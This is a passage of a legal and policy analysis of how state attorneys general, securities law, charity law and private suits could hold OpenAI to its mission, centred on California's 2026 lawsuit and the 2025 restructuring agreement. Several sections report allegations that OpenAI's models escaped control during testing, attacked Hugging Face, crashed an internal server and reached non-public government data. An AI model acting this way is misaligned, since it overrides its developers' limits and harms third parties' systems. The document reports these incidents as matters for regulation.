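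Securities law protects investors, so politicians who want to use it against a lab have to frame their complaint as an investor's. Ten attorneys general did so on 12 May 2026, when they wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, about a possible OpenAI listing. Montana's Austin Knudsen led the group, all of them Republicans. They accused Altman of a history of self-dealing and pointed out that their states' pension funds might end up owning the stock. According to Legal Newsline, they wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose:

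- Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, or might in future
- every deal in which he sought OpenAI's participation for the benefit of a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed it
- the board's specific findings when it dismissed him in November 2023, and what it has done since
- how OpenAI will manage his conflicts of interest after it lists.

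The third item could be the most valuable to mission supporters, because OpenAI has never published those findings in detail. The SEC declined to comment to AFP and is not obliged to do what the attorneys general asked.

A false statement in a prospectus is much riskier for a company than a false statement to a Senate committee. Investors who bought stock in the offering can sue over a material falsehood, usually without having to prove that the company knew about it. But disclosure law requires only that investors be told the truth. If a prospectus fully explained Altman's stake in Cerebras, whose chips OpenAI has agreed to buy for more than $10 billion, an investor could decide whether to accept the conflict of interest. Charity law would still require someone to ask whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit, which is why EyesOnOpenAI took the same contract to California's attorney general,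 Rob Bonta.

### Laws for every large developer

A statute can require companies to change what they do, as well as what they tell people. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which binds Anthropic as well as OpenAI, though Anthropic was never a charity. California has since passed one law on children's safety with companion chatbots and another on toys that contain chatbots, but neither had taken effect when the state Attorney General's Office mentioned them at the start of October 2026.

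Californians can also pass statutes through ballot measures, which the legislature usually cannot amend without voter approval. A lab's lobbyists would therefore have a harder time weakening a measure on AI charities. No such measure appears to have reached voters by November 2026.

Congress can override state laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose a provision in a defence bill that would have overridden state laws on the risks of AI (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office says California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opposed three such federal attempts, including this one. Such a law would probably not affect charity law, because charity law was not written for AI, but it could undo much of what a state had done to cover labs without a charity.

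In September 2026 Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) notes that a comprehensive bill was still before Congress in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The major labs have signed an agreement organised by the White House to develop AI responsibly, but NPR points out that it is nonbinding. A voluntary agreement has much the same weakness as a mission, because the company can usually decide later what it meant.

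### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Attorneys general can act without an AI statute. In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* described it as the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks.

The California Attorney General's Office brings its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but developed them without enough safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI removes some protections from its models while it trains and tests them. According to Bonta, it assured the public that these tests ran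 under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies.

The complaint makes two legal claims. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by misleading people about safety and by letting its models enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. To decide this claim, the court must weigh the danger against the social value of OpenAI's conduct. Bonta argues that the value of unsafe testing is too small to justify the risk, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

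OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that he cannot tell how serious they were, because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". That response is hard to reconcile with the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised his office timely information about its operations.

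Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and develop its models safely. He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up related profits, and he wants each defendant to pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. NPR reported that he is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and equitable relief (court orders based on fairness).

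The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. At that rate, a misleading safety claim that reached a million customers could cost each defendant as much as $2.5 billion. A judge would have a lot of discretion over the actual amount.

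OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He also told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point is an argument for general law, because if every lab has the problem, a promise that only one lab made cannot solve it.

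Bonta can apply the same two laws to OpenAI's competitors. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That month, Public Citizen and three other groups wrote the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. Public Citizen's earlier demand that Bonta consider dissolving OpenAI's nonprofit would not have applied to the other four.

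Only California and Delaware have had a serious role in supervising OpenAI's charity, but other states can use general law too. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, less than three weeks after his state joined the letter to the SEC. He accused them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, the Associated Press reported.

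California's case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on either claim. Bonta was still making his argument to the public in a 22 November newsletter, quoted in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Protecting the public and keeping a promise to it

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on nuisance, but no charity statute. Press accounts list the same two claims. The lawsuit does not claim breach of charitable trust, which is easy to miss because Bonta is suing a nonprofit that he also supervises as a charity.

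In this lawsuit Bonta is enforcing laws made under the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people in it. A fire inspector uses this power when she closes a museum because a crate is blocking the emergency exit, and she would close a cinema for the same reason. If a trustee sold one of the museum's paintings to his brother at half price, the inspector could do nothing, because the sale would not make the building less safe, but the attorney general could sue over it under charity law.

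| | General law | Charity law |
|---|---|---|
| Labs it covers | Any lab that does business in the state | OpenAI, through its nonprofit |
| What the state must show | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct, or a danger to the community | Misuse of charitable property, or a breach of the directors' duties |
| Whether a promise matters | Only if it deceived people | Yes, if it restricts the charity's property |
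| Who receives the money | Government funds, or people who lost money | Normally the charity |

The same conduct can break both general law and charity law. Suppose OpenAI Group runs a dangerous test to save money, and the Foundation's directors know about it and do nothing. A nuisance claim would be about the danger to everyone else's computers, while a charity claim would be about whether the directors had neglected the mission. Bonta could win the nuisance claim without proving anything about the mission or persuading a judge to decide what benefits humanity, which may be why he chose it.

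If OpenAI secured its tests perfectly but moved its best researchers from safety work to advertising, a safety inspector would have no reason to object. Donors who gave money for AI that benefits humanity might object strongly. So might an attorney general acting for the public beneficiaries, though he would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached a duty.

Bonta's deception claim is the closest that general law comes to enforcing a promise. If a company tells customers that it constantly monitors its tests, and it doesn't, the state can sue over the statement even if the company never had a mission. This gives some legal force to public statements, which are otherwise the weakest kind of promise. But the claim works best against statements about current facts. It works less well against statements like OpenAI's in 2015 that it hoped to benefit humanity, which described a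 goal OpenAI may well have sincerely held.

One official can use both kinds of law at once. In September 2025, while Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, they wrote to the company about the deaths of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, promised to address their concerns. Bonta reminded OpenAI that antitrust, consumer-protection and criminal laws applied to it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). He could also challenge the restructuring, which OpenAI badly wanted, so the company had an extra reason to respond politely. Bonta no longer had that leverage when he sent his 2026 subpoena, because OpenAI had completed the restructuring.

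### What general law leaves out

People who want someone to enforce the mission itself can reply that general law usually comes late. In 2000 Santa Clara County, later joined by other counties and cities, sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in Californian homes, using a public nuisance theory like Bonta's. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, when many of the children who had lived with the paint in 2000 were already adults. A similar delay could matter more for AI models, which change much faster than houses.

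Bonta sued within four months of the July attack, and a judge can issue a temporary order before trial if the danger is urgent enough. Charity law has not clearly been faster, since *Musk v. OpenAI* took 21 months and ended because of a missed deadline. The inside representatives can act sooner than any court, if they choose to. But a judge who found that a training run was a public nuisance could order OpenAI to stop it, which the Safety and Security Committee may have no power to do.

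A more basic limitation is that laws set minimum standards. No legislature requires an AI company to help a competitor that is closer to AGI, as OpenAI promised to do in its Charter, and none seems likely to soon. A private agreement between two competitors to do this might even draw antitrust scrutiny. A mission can commit a lab to more than most voters or competitors would accept as a general rule, which is partly why people gave money and work to labs that had one.

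Lawmakers also have their own interests. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which counts in his favour. But a legislature that depends on the labs' growth to fund schools has a reason to set low minimum standards.

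Elected officials do not represent everyone affected, either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, but Australians cannot vote for him or for anyone in Congress. Australia can pass its own laws, though it may struggle to enforce them against a company in San Francisco. Under charity law, Australians are at least among OpenAI's beneficiaries.

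General law also does not return charitable assets, and it could make the charity poorer. If a judge imposed the $2.5 billion penalty from the earlier example on each defendant, the Foundation would pay its own $2.5 billion from charitable property. Because it owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, it would also bear roughly $650 million of the company's penalty. The public beneficiaries would be more than $3 billion worse off on paper, although they might gain much more from safer testing. A successful charity claim over the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's staff and technology would instead move money or control toward the nonprofit.

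In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta for a valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments under the 2025 agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. A court could grant everything Bonta seeks in the November lawsuit without settling either question. That lawsuit, which treats OpenAI as a dangerous business, does not stop him from also bringing a charity case against the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties as trustees.

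## Whether public enforcement is enough without a private right to sue

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors to enforce charity law, but the public beneficiaries cannot make him do so. Supporters of leaving enforcement to attorneys general think this does little harm. They argue that if attorneys general have the means and the will to enforce charity law, private lawsuits mostly add legal bills, and the charity pays its share with money meant for its mission. Critics reply that an attorney general may have too few lawyers, or political reasons not to act, which leaves nobody to represent the beneficiaries. Much of this disagreement is about facts, and researchers have gathered some of the evidence.

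### How many people supervise charities

The best national figures are more than ten years old. They come from *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), the first systematic study of how American states oversee charities, conducted by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The researchers analysed the laws of 56 states and territories, surveyed 61 offices in 2013 and 2014 (92% replied), and interviewed officials from 39 of them by telephone. They promised confidentiality, so the results do not identify California or Delaware.

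Researchers counted about 355 people overseeing charities in 48 jurisdictions, including accountants and support staff. Fifteen jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, ten more had fewer than three, and nine had at least ten. Staffing had held fairly steady through the recession that began in 2008, though the researchers noted that many offices could hardly have had fewer staff. *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight* (2016), a commentary on the findings, called the shortage "stark".

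Many attorney general's offices also hear little about what charities are doing. Of 44 offices, 43% required charities to notify them of a merger, and only 14% required notice when a charity amended its founding document. The 21 days' notice that Bonta got from OpenAI is more than many offices require.

The survey did not count how often states took action, so it cannot show how much misconduct they missed. Cindy Lott told Nonprofit Quarterly that officials usually prefer to fix a charity's problems quietly, and that as a result "we don't know the true extent of enforcement". The Urban Institute reanalysed the answers in 2018 and found that offices with more staff did a wider range of enforcement work. But the data do not measure the strength or amount of that work, as the institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* acknowledges. Nobody appears to have repeated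 the survey since.

These figures support private suits against an ordinary charity more than against OpenAI. A scholarship fund in a state with the equivalent of half a full-time regulator could misspend its money for years before anyone noticed. California almost certainly has one of the nine larger offices, and it spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the company had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general and was better for them.

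The 2025 agreement covers less of the cost of monitoring OpenAI year after year than of reviewing a single transaction. The Foundation must pay for Bonta's experts when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to pay for an AI engineer to join him at an ordinary quarterly meeting.

### The Hershey sale

A well-staffed office is not much use to the beneficiaries if the attorney general has other priorities. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust still controlled the Hershey company, and much of the school's wealth depended on that one stock. The trustees announced a plan to sell the company that July. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it could harm the town of Hershey. He obtained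 a preliminary injunction, and the trustees dropped the plan in September.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimates that stopping the sale cost all of Hershey's stockholders together about $2.7 billion, of which the trust's share was roughly $850 million. The paper uses an event study, which predicts how a stock would have moved with the rest of the market and attributes the remaining movement to the news. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when the plan became public, a gain of more than 25% after allowing for the market. When the trustees cancelled the sale, the shares dropped to $65, a loss of nearly 12% on the same basis.

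That is a great deal of money for a school to lose because of the official who was supposed to protect it. But share prices don't show why Fisher acted or how the sale might have affected Hershey's workers, and some of the gain that investors expected may have depended on a buyer closing factories. This is also a single, notorious case. Even so, it shows that an attorney general can favour local voters over a charity's beneficiaries. That is a reasonable worry in any state that wants to keep OpenAI's headquarters.

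The sale might have failed even with a private right to sue, since Fisher would have opposed it anyway. That right would have mattered more in a second dispute at the same school. In 2002, after the alumni association complained, Fisher's office and the people running the trust agreed to reforms. The following year they loosened the agreement. The association sued to restore the original terms, and in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006) the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that it had no standing. Bonta and OpenAI can also loosen their 2025 agreement by mutual consent, and a California court that followed Pennsylvania's reasoning would dismiss a suit by any advocacy group that objected.

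### Who got $3 billion from Blue Cross

Blue Cross of California's restructuring ended much better for the public, though the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, secured the money rather than the attorney general. In 1993 the insurer, then a nonprofit, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary to investors, raising roughly $500 million. It argued that it owed nothing to charity because it had not converted into a for-profit. Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, and some state legislators campaigned against this, and the department came to agree with them. In 1996 Blue Cross endowed two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with more than $3 billion.

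Opponents of private suits can point out that Consumers Union did not need to win one. Supporters can answer that the department had let the 1993 stock sale go ahead without any such payment, and might never have asked for one if outsiders had kept quiet. I think the supporters' argument is slightly stronger, but the department also controlled approvals that Blue Cross needed. Bonta had similar leverage over OpenAI until October 2025. He could regain some of it if OpenAI Group has to alter the Foundation's special stock before listing its shares.

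### The first year of the 2025 agreement

Outside experts disagreed about the agreement from the start. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Others warned that the company could still end up in charge.

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the two attorneys general. It rated five as met and three as possibly broken. It could only presume compliance with eight more, mostly because no public information suggested otherwise. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The table combines its findings with later events.

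| What OpenAI agreed to | What is public | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | Both remain in San Francisco | Any private talk of leaving |
| Let the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors | It still holds the special stock; two new directors joined both boards in July 2026 | Whether it has considered removing anyone |
| Keep the mission and publish the Charter | No announced change; the Charter is still online | How OpenAI would decide to stop competing and help another lab |
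| Consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's certificate | Whether directors applied it to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack |
| Let the Safety and Security Committee require safeguards or halt a release | The committee has formally requested two delays | Which models, when and why; the contract that sets out its approval right |
| Give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | By September it had staff for grants, but no chief executive and no known oversight staff | The services contract; what help the committee has requested |
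| Have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | How much influence he has |
| Have a majority of independent directors and three independent committees | Altman is the only executive on the company's board | Who sits on the committees; how the board judges independence |
| Reduce risks to teenagers | New protections, and lawsuits calling them inadequate | OpenAI's internal evidence on how well they work |
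| Publish a progress report at least once a year | None by early September 2026 | The evidence behind whatever OpenAI chooses to report |
| Meet the attorney general's office regularly | Nothing | Dates, agendas and answers |
| Give 21 days' notice of major changes | No known change that required notice | Any notice given privately |
| Train directors who sit on both boards | Nothing | Whether the training took place |

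Outsiders can check where OpenAI has its headquarters, but they can see very little of how its directors make safety decisions. The best evidence comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Although Musk lost, the public learned something important through his suit that neither OpenAI nor Bonta had announced. It isn't clear whether either delay came after the agreement.

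Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less encouraging answer at the same trial. When lawyers asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company did the research "and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The OpenAI Foundation's website gives a similar impression. It presents three priority programmes, including life sciences and AI resilience. A charity can both make grants and supervise a company, but supervising also needs people, and the committee's members are all part-time.

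The Hugging Face attack was the hardest test of the safety terms. On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack began within the week. The advice, the patch and the resumption all look like safety decisions, so the mission-only rule should have applied to them. But staff may have made all three without telling a director. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures.

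By then OpenAI's executives should have been available for two or three quarterly meetings with Bonta's office. Neither side has said whether they discussed the security of OpenAI's tests. The office does learn things the public doesn't. NPR reported that OpenAI had admitted more losses of control to the state than it had disclosed publicly. But The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By mid-November Bonta had sued, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported that his office said OpenAI had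 not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

The lawsuit is good evidence that Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court, and also evidence that even a state with subpoena power could not get the answers it wanted. A private plaintiff would have started with less power to get them. She could have demanded documents once a judge let the case proceed, but probably not before the attack, because she would have had no reason to sue.

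OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day Bonta sued, announced that four outside research organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations may find problems that a lawyer would miss. But they are evaluating the technology, and they could find excellent monitoring at a company whose directors routinely put revenue first.

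People who complain to the attorney general also get little information back. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the allegation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Checking the coalition's report card

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wants an independent charity to hold the nonprofit's assets, published an *OpenAI Report Card* for the agreement's first anniversary. It is an advocate's assessment, and its claims vary in quality.

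The coalition says OpenAI met the minimum requirements on board control "but not the intent". It is right that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors stay off the company's board. But it also complains that OpenAI appointed Christiano "at the last minute", when by the coalition's own count he arrived about six weeks early. The coalition missed a better argument based on the agreement's wording, which calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, a newcomer does not count, and OpenAI should have taken an existing director off the company's board. I don't expect the two attorneys general to press the point, because they probably care more about having a second independent voice.

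The coalition also claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. It cites *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), which compared tax filings and reported that the word "safely" had been dropped. But the agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring closed. Dropping the word from a tax filing may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not by itself break the agreement.

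The report card says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since then", but its own details spread these over roughly two years, and OpenAI disbanded the first two, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. The coalition also overstates what the agreement says about staffing, since no term requires the Foundation to give its safety committee a staff. OpenAI Group must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs and requests, and if they disagree, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong right, but if the Foundation never asks for safety staff, the company does not clearly break its promise by providing none.

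The strongest part of the report card concerns conflicts of interest. The coalition puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI. It calls these dealings self-dealing, which is more than the evidence shows. In its letter to Bonta about the Cerebras contract, which Russell describes in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, the coalition relied on California's procedures for approving a charity's self-dealing transactions. Those procedures cover deals made by the charity itself, but OpenAI's business now belongs to OpenAI Group, so the coalition might need a different legal argument. Unlike the coalition, Bonta can ask for the board's minutes and find out whether anyone checked the price.

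### Four ways to widen the right to sue

Lawmakers do not have to choose between one official plaintiff and eight billion private ones.

States could make it easier to bring relator suits, in which a private party sues in the state's name, at its own expense, with the attorney general's permission. California already allows these suits. Making them easier would help an office that wanted to challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets but could not spare the lawyers. It would not help if the attorney general opposed the case, because he could refuse permission or dismiss the suit later. A legislature could at least require him to answer requests in writing, with reasons, within 90 days. The most likely abuse is a competitor paying for a lawsuit brought with the state's authority. The attorney general could also grant permission to political allies and refuse it to everyone else.

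A statute could list people who are likely to know what went wrong, such as former directors, large donors and former safety staff, and let any of them ask a judge for permission to sue. The charity would not have to hand over documents until the judge found the case plausible. A politically cautious attorney general could then no longer block every suit. But Musk would qualify under almost any sensible list, since he was both a large donor and a director. Excluding competitors would keep him out, but it would also prevent cases like the one that produced Kolter's testimony. I would let a competitor apply, provided the attorney general had to approve any settlement.

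California has a Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers before the state's utilities commission. A similar publicly funded office for AI charities could attend the quarterly meetings, read the safety committee's minutes and sue if necessary. It would help with the shortage of time and expertise that the 2016 survey suggests. Ten million dollars a year would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, about a ninth of the staff that Lott and colleagues counted in 48 jurisdictions. If the Foundation paid, the annual cost would be about 0.005% of its roughly $200 billion stake. But if the legislature controlled the budget, it could cut it after the advocate angered an influential company. Most people with the right expertise would also come from the labs and might hope to return. An advocate that found no real problems might invent some to justify its budget.

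In England and Wales, section 115 of the Charities Act 2011 lets "any person interested" in a charity sue over how its trustees run it. The Court of Appeal held in *Re Hampton Fuel Allotment Charity* (1989) that an interested person needs a stake materially greater than, or different from, that of an ordinary member of the public. Before suing, the person needs consent from the regulator, the Charity Commission, or from a High Court judge if the commission refuses. The commission should normally refuse if it can deal with the problem itself.

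In OpenAI's case, the most useful part of the English rule is that someone refused permission to sue by an official can still ask a judge. That would have given the Hershey alumni a real opportunity to be heard. But as with American "special interest" suits, an ordinary member of humanity would probably not qualify. The rule also favours people with strong interests of their own, who may want something bad for everybody else. And California has no separate charity commission, so unless it created one, the attorney general would decide whether to let someone else bring a case he had declined to bring himself.

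I would combine the English appeal to a judge with a short list of people eligible to sue, and pay for some permanent expertise in the attorney general's office. None of these designs would apply to Anthropic, because it has no charitable assets.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A good study would start with the complaints that attorneys general receive. Researchers could randomly sample closed files from several states, with the same confidentiality that Lott and colleagues promised, and ask independent charity lawyers which complaints deserved action. If the offices had acted on nearly all of those, the case for private suits would be weak. If they had dropped many of them, the files might also show whether the reason was politics or a lack of money.

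Lott and colleagues counted 30 states that had enacted the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that lets the person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The states adopted it in different years, so researchers could compare lawsuits, legal costs and recovered assets before and after adoption. The comparison could test the old fear that letting donors sue would overwhelm charities with lawsuits. It would be imperfect, because the code mainly covers trusts and OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation.

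The most useful evidence about OpenAI would be the record of its meetings with Bonta's office before July 2026 and the safety committee's minutes for the same months. If OpenAI's executives described the early escapes and Bonta's staff did not follow up, the office lacked either expertise or the will to act, and an outside plaintiff might have supplied what was missing. If the executives did not mention the escapes, a stricter duty to report would have helped more than a right to sue. If the office had privately demanded changes that OpenAI failed to make, public enforcement was working better than it appeared to be, though not well enough to prevent the attack.

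## Whether the missions are definite enough to enforce

Even if California let every mission supporter and public beneficiary sue OpenAI, they would still have to show that it had departed from its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI argued that capping investors' returns served this mission, and in 2025 it argued that removing the caps in a restructuring would serve it better. Both arguments may have been right when OpenAI made them. If the same mission can justify opposite decisions, a judge will seldom be able to find that either one violated it.

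The attorney general, a dissenting director and a donor would all face this difficulty. A plaintiff with the right to sue still needs to identify a standard that the directors have failed to meet.

The 1977 California case *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* shows how much the wording of a mission matters. A charity whose articles committed it to running a hospital in Los Angeles leased the hospital to a company and planned to spend the rent on free clinics for the poor. The appeals court held that the charity could not give up the hospital, even though the clinics were a legitimate charitable cause. If the articles had committed the charity to improving health in Los Angeles, it would probably have won.

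### The texts and their changes

| Document | Purpose | Safety | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, 2015 | To fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" that "will benefit the public" | No mention | Binding until OpenAI amended it |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | One of four principles | Policy, which OpenAI agreed in 2025 to publish |
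| Operating agreement of OpenAI's capped-profit company | To ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity" | Part of the mission | Contract, until October 2025 |
| OpenAI's certificate as amended, 2020 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | No mention | Binding on the nonprofit |
| OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Part of the mission | Statement to the tax authority |
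| OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 | Same words as the amended certificate | No mention | Statement to the tax authority |
| OpenAI Group's certificate, 2025 | Same mission as the nonprofit | Separate rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Binding on the company's directors |
| Anthropic's stated public benefit | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | "Responsible" | Binding, but directors balance it against other interests |

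OpenAI's tax filings have received the most attention. OpenAI included the word "safely" in the mission statement on its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, but not on its 2024 return, which it filed in late 2025. The Conversation (2026) argued that the change signalled a higher priority for profit, and that the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group would be hard to hold accountable for safety because neither organization's mission mentions it.

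OpenAI did not change its legal purpose when it changed its tax filing. A Delaware nonprofit changes its purpose by amending its certificate, and Not For Private Gain (2025) traces the present wording to an amendment of April 2020. The 2015 certificate did not mention safety either. So for at least two years, OpenAI described its mission more generously to the tax authority than in the certificate that bound it.

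A plaintiff could still offer the 2023 return as outside evidence that OpenAI understood its mission to include safety. She could add the 2017 registration form, in which OpenAI told California's attorney general that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". The newer wording makes this argument harder for decisions that OpenAI made after it changed the return.

The removal of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more, because a lab that described itself that way could hardly use a revenue target to defend a hasty release.

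OpenAI did drop one binding reference to safety. The capped-profit company's operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, made "safe" AGI part of its mission, but the agreement lapsed when OpenAI Group replaced that company. In exchange, the attorneys general secured the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions, which is more specific but covers fewer decisions.

Elon Musk made most of his gifts before the 2020 amendment, which raises a separate question of whether the earlier purposes still govern them. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the highest court in Massachusetts let a charity amend its purposes but required it to use gifts received under the old purposes for those purposes. The court pointed out that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to turn it into a vivisection laboratory. A California judge who agreed might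 require OpenAI to use its early donations in line with the 2015 wording, including its qualified commitment to open source.

The 2025 agreement protects the missions' current wording fairly well. OpenAI has to notify the California Attorney General only if it changes the company's mission, but the agreement requires the nonprofit's mission to be identical, so OpenAI could hardly change one without the other.

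### Building AGI or making sure it goes well

The short text of the mission is also easy to misdescribe. In a podcast interview quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the true mission was for AGI to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to build it. But in its May 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI described the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity".

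A board that stops work would fail a mission to develop AGI, but a mission to make AGI go well may require it to stop. The certificate supports the second version, which is Brockman's, so a director who voted to halt a project could cite its plain wording in her defense.

The words "all of humanity" cannot mean that every person must gain from every decision. If they did, a translation model that put one translator out of work would breach the mission. A judge would have to let directors weigh some people's losses against other people's gains, which gives directors a great deal of discretion.

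### Promises that a judge could check

Some of OpenAI's promises in the 2025 agreement, such as the annual progress report and the 21 days' notice, are definite enough that a judge could quickly decide whether OpenAI had kept them. It would be much harder to decide whether a report did "demonstrate its progress toward its mission".

The most unusual promise in OpenAI's Charter is only partly testable. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

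A judge could easily tell whether OpenAI was still competing, but would have trouble deciding whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic might count as safety-conscious, and OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). But Anthropic led in coding and productivity tools, which does not prove that it is closer to AGI. Not For Private Gain noted that Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI could also deny that Anthropic shares its values. A judge would probably accept any answer the directors had reached honestly.

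The attorney general could more easily find out whether the Foundation's directors had ever discussed when the commitment would apply. If they had not, she could accuse them of neglect without having to prove that Anthropic was two years from AGI.

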